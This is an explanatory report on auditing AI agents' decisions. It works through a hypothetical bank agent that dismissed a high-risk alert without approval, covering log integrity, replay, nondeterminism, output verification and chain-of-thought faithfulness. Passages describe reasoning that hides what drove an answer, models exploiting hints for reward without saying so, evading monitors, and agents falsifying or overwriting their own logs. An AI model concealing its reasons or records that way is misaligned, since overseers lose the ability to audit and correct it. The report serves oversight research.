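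Records can also be incomplete by accident. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent dropped calls from the log in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five agents would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

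Reviewers cannot rely on careful reading to detect altered records. When researchers carefully changed one detail in some records, 37% of the altered records were flagged by a majority of readers, as were 10% of the unaltered ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why even an intact log may not be enough to decide whether a claim is true. In the bank's case, two different histories could produce the same log, down to every fingerprint. In one, the agent dismissed three high-risk alerts, all with approval. In the other, it also dismissed a fourth without approval and never logged it. A reviewer who has only that log can't tell which history is real, and so can't confirm that an analyst approved every high-risk dismissal.

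Disproving the claim that every dismissal was approved takes much less evidence than supporting it. One confirmed dismissal is enough if the record of approvals is complete and contains no approval for it. To support the claim, a reviewer needs evidence that would reveal any dismissal missing from the log.

### Comparing the log with a record the agent did not write

That evidence has to come from a record kept by someone other than the party whose conduct is in question. The bank's alert software could keep its own list of closed alerts. The service that provides the sanctions list could log each search, and its log might include the name missing from the agent's log. The reviewer would then compare the records. An event that appears only in the outside record suggests an omission, and one that appears only in the agent's log suggests a fabrication.

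Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a separate ledger. The ledger recorded the messages between the surrounding software and the model, the programs started and the files changed. It exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test, they set the comparison rules before producing any records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

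The advance commitment makes that result more persuasive than an earlier one, in which the method found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions named beforehand. The number of clean records flagged fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added more exceptions.

The ledger needs to record actions as well as messages. In 14 runs, the researchers changed test results before the model or the log received them, so the ledger's copy of the messages contained the false results. Eleven of these runs had a failed test to disguise, and in all eleven the ledger had separately recorded the test program's failure code.

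With this setup, reviewers must trust whoever runs the ledger instead, but they can also check the ledger against the model provider's own records. The provider's copies of 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. All the tasks were coding jobs lasting at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a bank. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made those judgements from the source code. A model from a second vendor also found no such record, but human annotators did not check this point.

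An outside record may still not settle what happened. In Zhao's worked example, a signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four sent from the agent's account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. Until another record identifies the sender, nobody can say whether the agent broke the rule on approvals.

### Lost and scattered records

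Many systems limit a log's size and overwrite the oldest entries when it fills up. An agent stuck in a loop could overwrite the record of an earlier mistake, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker could flood the log deliberately. Their design keeps the log in a store that the agent can't modify, which also stops the agent from falsifying its own record. Without such a store, the log could lose entries whenever the software undid a failed run by cutting the history back to an earlier point.

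Some agents also carry memories from one run to the next. If the bank's agent noted in January that a customer was low-risk and relied on that note in June, the board reviewing the June dismissal would need the January transcript. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the source material kept for as long as the memory it produced. With a fixed retention period of 90 days, the January transcript would be gone by June.

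When several organisations hold parts of the record, each deletes its part on its own schedule, so the shortest retention period can limit how much the board can reconstruct. The bank might still have the agent's log after the model provider has deleted the prompts and replies. Legal minimum retention periods may not apply equally to every supplier. Rerunning the decision later also requires the old model version. Nian and colleagues describe it as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict from partial records when none of them holds the complete record.

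When a record has been lost, Zhao recommends reporting two separate findings. In another part of the email example, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the approval log. The first finding is that reviewers cannot determine whether the email was approved, and the second is that losing the log entries was a failure of record-keeping.

A custodian may also hold evidence that it believes it has lost. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon. According to press accounts, Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the collision. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company partly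 liable. The plaintiffs could challenge what Tesla said about its records only because the data had also survived in the car.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes only an agent's final output remains, for example after someone pastes it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still work out which of several agents had written each part. In their method, each agent has a secret key that shifts its choice of words in a pattern too subtle for a reader to notice. The auditor holds all the keys and moves along the text, checking which agent's pattern fits best. A change in the best fit suggests that another agent took over.

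With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models, asked to divide the same text by author, got fewer than a third right. The best existing way of marking text came much closer, reaching about 84% in one setting.

A second experiment tested whether an auditor could use transcripts of failed runs to identify the agent responsible for the failure. On complete transcripts, the auditor was right 33% to 54% of the time, depending on how it searched. With all agent identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5% with the hidden patterns, and to between 0% and 4.2% without them. Identifying the exact step that caused the failure was harder, with accuracy between 4.5% and 14.7%. The drop from over 80% to under 25% does not measure the effect of removing identifiers, because the two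 experiments had different tasks and data.

Even perfect attribution would leave most of an audit undone, because the text doesn't show which tools an agent used or whether anyone approved its actions, and an agent that wrote none of it leaves no trace. The method also requires developers to install the keys in advance. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the experiments did not test deliberate forgery. The method would be useless to the bank, because the single word "dismissed" is far too short to carry a statistical pattern.

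### Keeping records against deleting them

The bank's board wants old transcripts kept in case someone later disputes a decision, but the longer they are stored, the more chances staff or intruders have to misuse customers' details. Data-protection law generally favours collecting and keeping no more data than a purpose requires. A hash chain appears to make deletion harder, since removing an entry breaks the links after it.

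One solution is to chain only the fingerprints and keep the encrypted text elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of each event and can disclose events to a reviewer one at a time. If each entry has its own key, the bank can destroy the key for an old alert, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The board could still verify that the entry had existed, but it could no longer check any rule that depended on the entry's contents. The bank could therefore delete full transcripts early and keep the few fields its rules need, such as the risk score and the approval, for longer. Zhao similarly proposes that second writers record only what a reviewer needs to decide the claim.

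Once a dispute begins, a court may stop deletion altogether. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, wanted ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI usually removed deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments to people who were not involved in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

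OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. The order applied only to future deletions, so it could not restore chats that OpenAI had erased before May.

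## Replaying a past decision

The bank's board can read the record of the agent's run or rerun parts of the system. Each kind of replay needs different material and helps the board answer a different question.

| Replay | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | The stored transcript | The recorded events in order | What happened, according to the record? |
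| Recorded-response replay | The transcript and the original software | A second set of events to compare with the log | Does the software produce the logged run from the stored responses? |
| Controlled rerun | The original case, the original model and frozen tools | A new decision on the old evidence | How does the model decide when it gets the same evidence again? |
| Live rerun | The original case, with current tools and data | A new decision on today's evidence | How would the system decide the case now? |

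### Replays that do not run the model

Playback doesn't need a working system, so it is still possible after the supplier has withdrawn the model. The board might see that a risk score of 91 came back just before the agent dismissed the alert. Playback doesn't test whether the bank's software would have produced those log entries from those model replies, but a recorded-response replay does.

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, agent software built around this kind of replay. Most agent software writes a log alongside its work and keeps the agent's current state elsewhere. ActiveGraph works out the current state by applying every logged event in order. Small routines watch for events, respond by calling a model or a tool, and add the results to the log as new events. In a replay:

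1. The software starts from the first event and lets the routines respond again.
2. When a routine is about to call the model, the software computes a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions.
3. It finds the logged response to a request with the same hash and returns that instead of calling the model. It handles tools in the same way, using the tool's name and inputs.
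4. It compares each new event with the logged one and stops at the first difference.

The last step applies only in strict mode. In permissive mode, the software calls the model when a request has no match and adds the reply as a new event. That suits a developer who has edited a prompt, but it could leave a reviewer with a mix of old and new decisions. Strict mode also exposes routines that read the clock or generate random numbers directly. ActiveGraph forbids this because it makes runs differ, but doesn't check for it in advance.

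A successful strict replay shows only that the software and the model's stored responses together reproduce the log. The model itself doesn't run, so even if it would dismiss this alert only one time in ten, a strict replay would end in a dismissal every time. Nakajima describes such a replay as proof that the run is reproducible but accepts this limit, writing that determinism here is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". In the paper's demonstration, an investment review, repeated runs produced the same 671 events, but the software answered all 103 model calls from recordings.

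A strict replay can also catch careless tampering. If an employee changed the stored risk score from 91 to 19, the next request to the model would contain 19, the request's hash would match nothing in the log, and the replay would stop. The replay could still miss the change if the employee also rewrote the requests and hashes, so the board needs the outside checkpoints too.

A variant of this method can test whether a remedy, such as a new check that enforces the bank's approval rule for high-risk alerts, would have stopped this dismissal. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe software that replays stored responses up to a chosen point and then runs new code on what the agent requested. They tried it on six recorded incidents. In one, a tool had treated a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. In all six, the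 faulty code failed the test and the corrected code passed. A replay that answered every call from the record could not distinguish the two versions, because the tool never ran.

Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together and used simulated models, so their result shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how many faults it would find. Each recording also covers only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and 110 were undetectable by any test built from the recordings. The bank's replay could show that the new check would have blocked this dismissal, but not that it works for other alerts. If developers forget to mark a call for recording, it runs live during the replay without warning.

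### Running the model again

A controlled rerun is hard to arrange because the agent may make a request it did not make originally. Khatchadourian (2026) warns in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a fixed list of stored responses is therefore not enough, and that the experiment needs a rule for requests with no stored response. If the bank's agent searches the sanctions list under a different spelling, the board could answer from an archived copy of the list, or stop the run and count it as a departure from the original. The board should choose the rule before the first rerun, since a rule chosen afterwards could favour the result it expected. It also has to reset the test system between runs, or the alert will already be closed when the second run starts.

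In a live rerun, the agent would look up today's customer profile, which might now mention the laundering. If the agent escalated the alert, the board would learn nothing about the original dismissal. A live rerun can show whether the present system would still dismiss such an alert. It can also have real effects, such as closing an alert or sending an email, so the board should connect the agent to a test copy of any tool that can change something.

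### Why the decision can change

Language models write one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose "dismiss" scores 2.2, "escalate" scores 0 and there are no other candidates. The software picks "dismiss" 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 99% at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed and scores give the same choice.

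Setting the temperature to zero may not be possible, because some leading models no longer accept the setting, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

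The scores had changed slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it orders the sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, other customers' traffic can therefore change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that selection. A bank that uses a supplier's server has no practical way to recreate a particular day's traffic.

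*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also attributes differences in output to the number and version of the processors. The problem is worse in models that write out long reasoning, because a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the text.

The supplier may also have changed the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered version identifiers, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A supplier can also change hidden instructions, content filters or the routing of requests without changing the model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published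 safety evaluation.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 access points to models every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for a single token and tested whether the average log probabilities had shifted. They found 9 likely changes across 14 access points at the provider Fireworks, or about 2.2 per access point per year. The rate at Chutes, another provider, was 0.8. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

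The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It works only if the provider returns probabilities, which 23% of reachable access points on one large gateway did. It can help the board only if someone was already monitoring the model when the agent dismissed the alert.

### The cost of making a model repeat itself

The batching problem can be solved by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement.

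The slowdown can be much larger. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixing the order of the sums could cut the number of tokens a server produces by up to 74%. Its alternative keeps the faster calculations but pads every batch to the same size while the model is writing, so that the order cannot change with traffic. In one comparison, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order and 32.6 with padding. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing a repeatable answer also slowed the ten others in its batch, cutting total output by 56%. It gives this effect on other customers as the reason suppliers rarely use these methods outside debugging and verification.

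Deterministic modes are nevertheless available. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A bank that runs its own model could also process requests one at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a local model run this way with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly. The guarantee in *CoRun* holds only if the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), settings, hardware, software and division of work between processors all stay the same.

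The bank can repeat the original decision exactly only if this mode was on when the agent handled the alert. If the bank switches it on just for the review, the reruns may match each other without matching the original. Repeatable runs also don't show how close the decision was. In this mode, ten runs with the same seed repeat the same calculation, so ten dismissals count as one result. To learn how often the model would dismiss the alert, the board has to vary the seed.

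### Checking the logged text against the model

A reviewer does not have to regenerate a logged text to test whether a particular model produced it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the verifier feeds the prompt and the logged text into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the verifier works out which token the model would have chosen with the original seed and compares it with the logged token. The verifier always continues from the logged text, so one mismatch does not carry over to the next token, whereas in a rerun one different token can change everything after it.

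The sampling method they study adds a seeded random amount to each token's score and picks the highest total. The test measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest one:

gap = (highest total) − (total for the logged token)

If the two totals are 5.00 and 4.98, rounding could explain why the server picked the other token. If they are 5 and 1, the supplier probably used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gap between the totals over many tokens and compares that average with the averages from trusted runs.

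More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a heavily compressed version that a supplier might use to save money. It was worse at detecting a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in one model when the honest runs came from two types of processor.

The board could use this test on the agent's logged reasoning and tool calls, but not on the single word "dismissed". Unlike a hash chain, the test could detect text that the software had falsified before logging it. But the verifier needs the model's weights, which only the supplier has if the model is closed.

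Several designs try to work around this. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the supplier publishes a hash of its model and commits to the scores behind each response, and auditors recheck a random sample of responses. The supplier can delete the stored data after a set period, so the data may be gone if a dispute arises months later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the supplier record intermediate results. The customer can then recompute these for selected parts of the model inside protected hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer without learning the weights.

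Earlier proofs of that kind were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model. They also point out that if a scheme checks only a model's internal results, a dishonest supplier could write the text itself, pass it through the model and submit internal results that match perfectly.

### What to preserve for a rerun

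Khatchadourian lists settings that a repeatable experiment has to record, as do Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. The causes of variation described above add several more settings to record.

| What the bank should keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The alert and customer profile as the agent received them | The rerun may include facts that staff added later |
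| The exact model version, or its weights | A general name may now lead to a different model |
| All instructions, tool definitions and permissions | The agent may have different options |
| The settings actually sent to the supplier, and any seed | The amount of chance in the decision may change |
| Tool responses, and a copy of the data behind them | The agent may make a request the record cannot answer |
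| The program that reads the model's answer, and the rule for stopping | The same answer may turn into a different decision |
| Filters, routing and document-search settings | The supplier's service may change what the model receives or returns |
| The serving software and type of hardware | Rounding may differ |

The bank may never see the supplier's hidden instructions, and it can't store the weights of a closed model, but its contract could require the supplier to keep both. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so this kind of preservation is technically possible.

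Access to an old model can end at different times on different services. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Rerunning a decision through another host may not reproduce the original system, because hosts can add their own filters or use a compressed version of the model.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commitment should keep it possible to rerun a retired model, but it doesn't give a review board the right to a rerun. The weights also don't include the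 instructions and filters that were used with the model.

Privacy measures can also prevent a faithful rerun. Chawla and Koul's software removes secrets and personal data before it stores anything. This matters little when the replay only tests code, but rerunning a model's decision requires the original text, because replacing a customer's name with a blank changes the case the model is given.

### How often agents repeat themselves: the IBM study

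Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, studied agents much like the bank's. In one task, the agent investigated a payment alert using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, then chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. In the other, it investigated faulty financial data and chose to repair, escalate or quarantine it. Each task had 50 invented cases and simulated tools. The study analysed 2,957 existing runs from 12 configurations, each combining a model and its settings with one task. Local models had eight runs per case, and models reached through a supplier had three.

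Two runs may reach the same decision, use the same set of tools, or use the same tools in the same order. A stricter comparison also requires each tool to receive the same inputs, and the strictest requires it to return the same results. Matching decisions don't guarantee matching tool use, or vice versa.

For each level, Khatchadourian calculated unanimity. A case *q* scores *U*(*q*) = 1 if all its runs match and 0 if any run differs. The configuration's score is the average over all its cases:

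*U* = (1/|*Q*|) Σ *U*(*q*)

Here |*Q*| is the number of cases. A score of 84% on 50 cases means that every run agreed in 42 of them. It doesn't mean that 84% of runs agreed. These are six of the twelve configurations:

| Task | Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alerts | GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
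| Alerts | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Faulty data | GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Faulty data | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Faulty data | Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

On faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. Some of that variation may be harmless, such as making two independent lookups in a different order. On the alerts, the model used the same set of tools in every run of every case, so only the order or number of calls varied. On faulty data, the set of tools changed in 44% of cases.

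GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern on the alerts. It repeated its sequence in 46 of 50 cases but its decision in only 43. In three cases, the decision changed while the sequence stayed the same. A board that found the same lookups in every rerun could not assume that the decision was stable too.

One of the faulty-data cases concerned a trade with a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined it in all three runs. In the first, the agent retrieved the details of the problem, looked up past repairs twice, checked reference data and called the tool that escalates a case to a person. In the other two, it checked the reference data sooner, looked up past repairs three times and never called the escalation tool. Someone who compared only the decisions would have missed that the agent tried to involve a person in one of the runs. The record does not show whether the escalation went through.

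The study's own records had serious faults, which Khatchadourian admits:

- When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default. The default for faulty data was "quarantine", and the records don't show where the software used it. The three matching decisions on the negative price may therefore not all have come from the model.
- The software rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision changed and left the tool results empty. Reviewers would most want the results in exactly those cases.
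- The logs gave a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had never included a temperature, so the supplier's default applied.
- The logs did not consistently keep the inputs to each tool. Two matching sequences could include sanctions checks on different people.

Another configuration scored 100% for repeating its sequence of tools because it never called any. The study also used models from 2025 or earlier and didn't measure whether a changed sequence caused harm. Its percentages are a poor guide to how often a current bank agent would change its decision. The gap between the columns is more useful, because it shows that a claim of repeatability means little unless it states the level of comparison.

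### Why the number of reruns matters

The chance of a unanimous result falls as the number of runs grows. Suppose a model dismisses an alert 90% of the time and escalates it 10% of the time, and each run is independent. The chance that all *k* runs agree is:

0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*

This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, although the model is the same. A supplier could therefore make its agent look more consistent just by running fewer trials.

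For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B both scored 84% on faulty data, but Claude Sonnet 4 was run three times per case and GPT-OSS 20B eight times. If every case had the same split between two decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 would make its more common decision about 94% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B about 98%. The models therefore probably differ despite their equal scores, although actual cases would not all have the same split.

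Khatchadourian also defines a measure without this problem, the share of later runs that match the first. With a 90/10 split, its expected value is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% for any number of runs. More runs only make the estimate more precise.

### If 7 of 10 reruns dismiss the alert

Suppose the board carries out ten controlled reruns with different seeds, and the agent dismisses the alert in seven and escalates it in three. The best estimate is that the model dismisses this alert 70% of the time, but with only ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Even if dismissal and escalation were equally likely, at least seven of ten runs would end in dismissal about 17% of the time, so the board can't yet say that dismissal is more likely. If 70 of 100 reruns ended in dismissal, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%, and the board could say that dismissal is more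 likely.

The board should not count the original dismissal as an eleventh run. It chose this case because the agent had dismissed it, so including that result would bias the estimate towards dismissal.

The three escalations show that the agent may or may not escalate the alert when given the same evidence. If the bank's procedure requires the same treatment for the same facts, this inconsistency is a fault in the system, whichever decision was right. The board can recommend that an analyst look at alerts on which repeated runs produce different decisions. It also has a baseline for any counterfactual rerun. If the decision changes 30% of the time when nothing has been edited, one changed decision after an edit to the risk score is weak evidence that the score mattered.

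Whether the original dismissal broke the rules depends on what the agent did that day and whether an analyst approved the dismissal. The evidence for both is in the original records, not the reruns. Even if all ten reruns ended in dismissal, that wouldn't excuse the decision, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Ten out of ten would also be consistent with a true dismissal rate as low as about 69%.

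If none of the ten reruns ended in dismissal, the board should suspect that the rerun differs from the original system or that the log is false. It could then ask the supplier to check the logged text against the model.

Before the first rerun, the board has to decide which differences between results matter. Mandl and colleagues propose treating two results as equivalent when they agree on every property that the next step in the process uses. For the bank, those properties might be the decision, the name in the sanctions search and whether the agent asked for approval, but not the wording of its reasoning. By that test, the seven dismissals may not all be equivalent. If the agent searched for the right person in four of them and for someone else in three, the board has found a problem it would have missed by counting only the decisions.

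## Finding out why the system decided as it did

The bank's log records that a risk score of 91 came back and that the agent then dismissed the alert, but not why. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* traces the legal demand for reasons to the growth of expert agencies, whose work judges could not redo. A judge who has the agency's reasons and its record can look for gaps without being an engineer or a chemist.

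A review board can look for an AI agent's reasons in the text the agent wrote during the run, in an explanation requested later, or in reruns with some of the conditions changed.

### Reasoning text and faithfulness

Many models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Suppose the bank's transcript includes one: the customer is a nurse, the transfers fit a nurse's salary and the sanctions search found nothing, so the alert is a false alarm. The text dates from the time of the decision and reads like a set of reasons, but its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it describes what produced the decision.

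*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful text. The last column shows how they apply to the bank.

| Condition | Meaning | How the bank's text could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | The agent would have dismissed the alert whatever the text said about the salary |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the stated reasoning | A manager's note settled the matter, and the rest is a rationalisation |
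| Completeness | The text includes every critical factor | The customer's address also counted, but the text omits it |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards of reasoning | The text compares weekly transfers with a monthly salary |

Barez and colleagues are less strict about soundness, because a model's text can describe its reasoning accurately even when that reasoning is bad. They also don't expect the text to describe every internal calculation.

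### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Researchers usually can't tell from a model's internal activity what caused an answer, so they plant a cause and look for it in the text:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
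4. They check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint and questions on subjects from general academic knowledge to graduate-level science. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail was not a sign of honesty. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their written reasoning acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

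Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models with publicly available weights. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

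These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's version and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Chua and Evans (2025) ran a third version in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and got 59%, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Even on the same texts, Young's two ways of judging acknowledgement gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, they gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The bank therefore can't apply a published rate to its own agent.

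A board can still use the range to judge how much weight to give the absence of an influence from the reasoning text. Suppose a manager had added a note to the customer's file calling the alert a false alarm, and the board puts the probability that the agent relied on it at 50%. The reasoning text doesn't mention the note. If the agent never claims an influence it didn't have and acknowledges real ones 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If it acknowledges them only 40% of the time, the board learns very little from the omission, because the probability falls only to 0.30/0.80, or about 38%.

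A board's findings also depend on which records the custodian keeps. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that stored only the agent's final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the sentence a board needs.

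### Influences that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's message, but the bank's agent would find the manager's note in the customer's file, through a tool call. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters how the hint reaches the model.

Researchers gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the user's preferences. The cue appeared in the same words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference, while others were material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. They counted the cue's influence as recorded only if the reasoning text contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

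All 15 models recorded the influence less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and user message by at most 7 points. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but sometimes only because they recorded less of what came from the user's message.

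Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer follows the cue without any record of it:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record it, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without recording it.

As a control, the researchers also asked each question without a cue and kept only the cases in which the model then took no firm position. Some answers may still have matched the preference by chance. The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models had not chosen to look anything up. Even so, this is the most relevant of the hint tests for the bank, because nearly all of its agent's information about a customer comes from tools.

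### Less to read in newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how easily an observer can infer a model's behaviour, chiefly from its reasoning text. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

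A board is more likely to meet problems that occur when nobody has told the model to hide anything, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers these. In its tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning text and answered questions about the run, such as whether a planted change had influenced the result. The second model did worse with Astra's texts than with Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra's were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

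In two of the test settings, longer texts did not close the gap. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the text contained a rationale that seemed independent of it. This is worse for a reviewer than an empty text, because an empty text shows that the reasons are missing. Observers who could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those who saw only the actions. In one set of health questions, Astra's final answers also cited the planted information more often than Sol's did.

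### Whether to rely on reasoning text

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes the strongest case for using a model's written reasoning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, views this text as a place for the model to work through a task. A model may be able to follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it needs to write out its work on a task with many steps, so those steps should appear in the text. Planning to sabotage a project without getting caught would probably require this kind of written work.

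METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, plus a clue to the answer, so a model that now answered correctly had probably used the clue. Some clues were puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing down steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model's written reasoning plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue. METR also had another model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs in which a clue of any kind had been used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

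That is good evidence about complicated reasoning, though it comes from 2025 models and a prompt that pushed them to use the clues. It is less reassuring for the bank, because the word "nurse" can influence a model without the model writing out any steps for a reviewer to find. METR's detector did well even on easy clues, but each clue gave away the whole answer to a problem the model couldn't solve. An occupation that only nudges the agent towards dismissal would be harder to detect.

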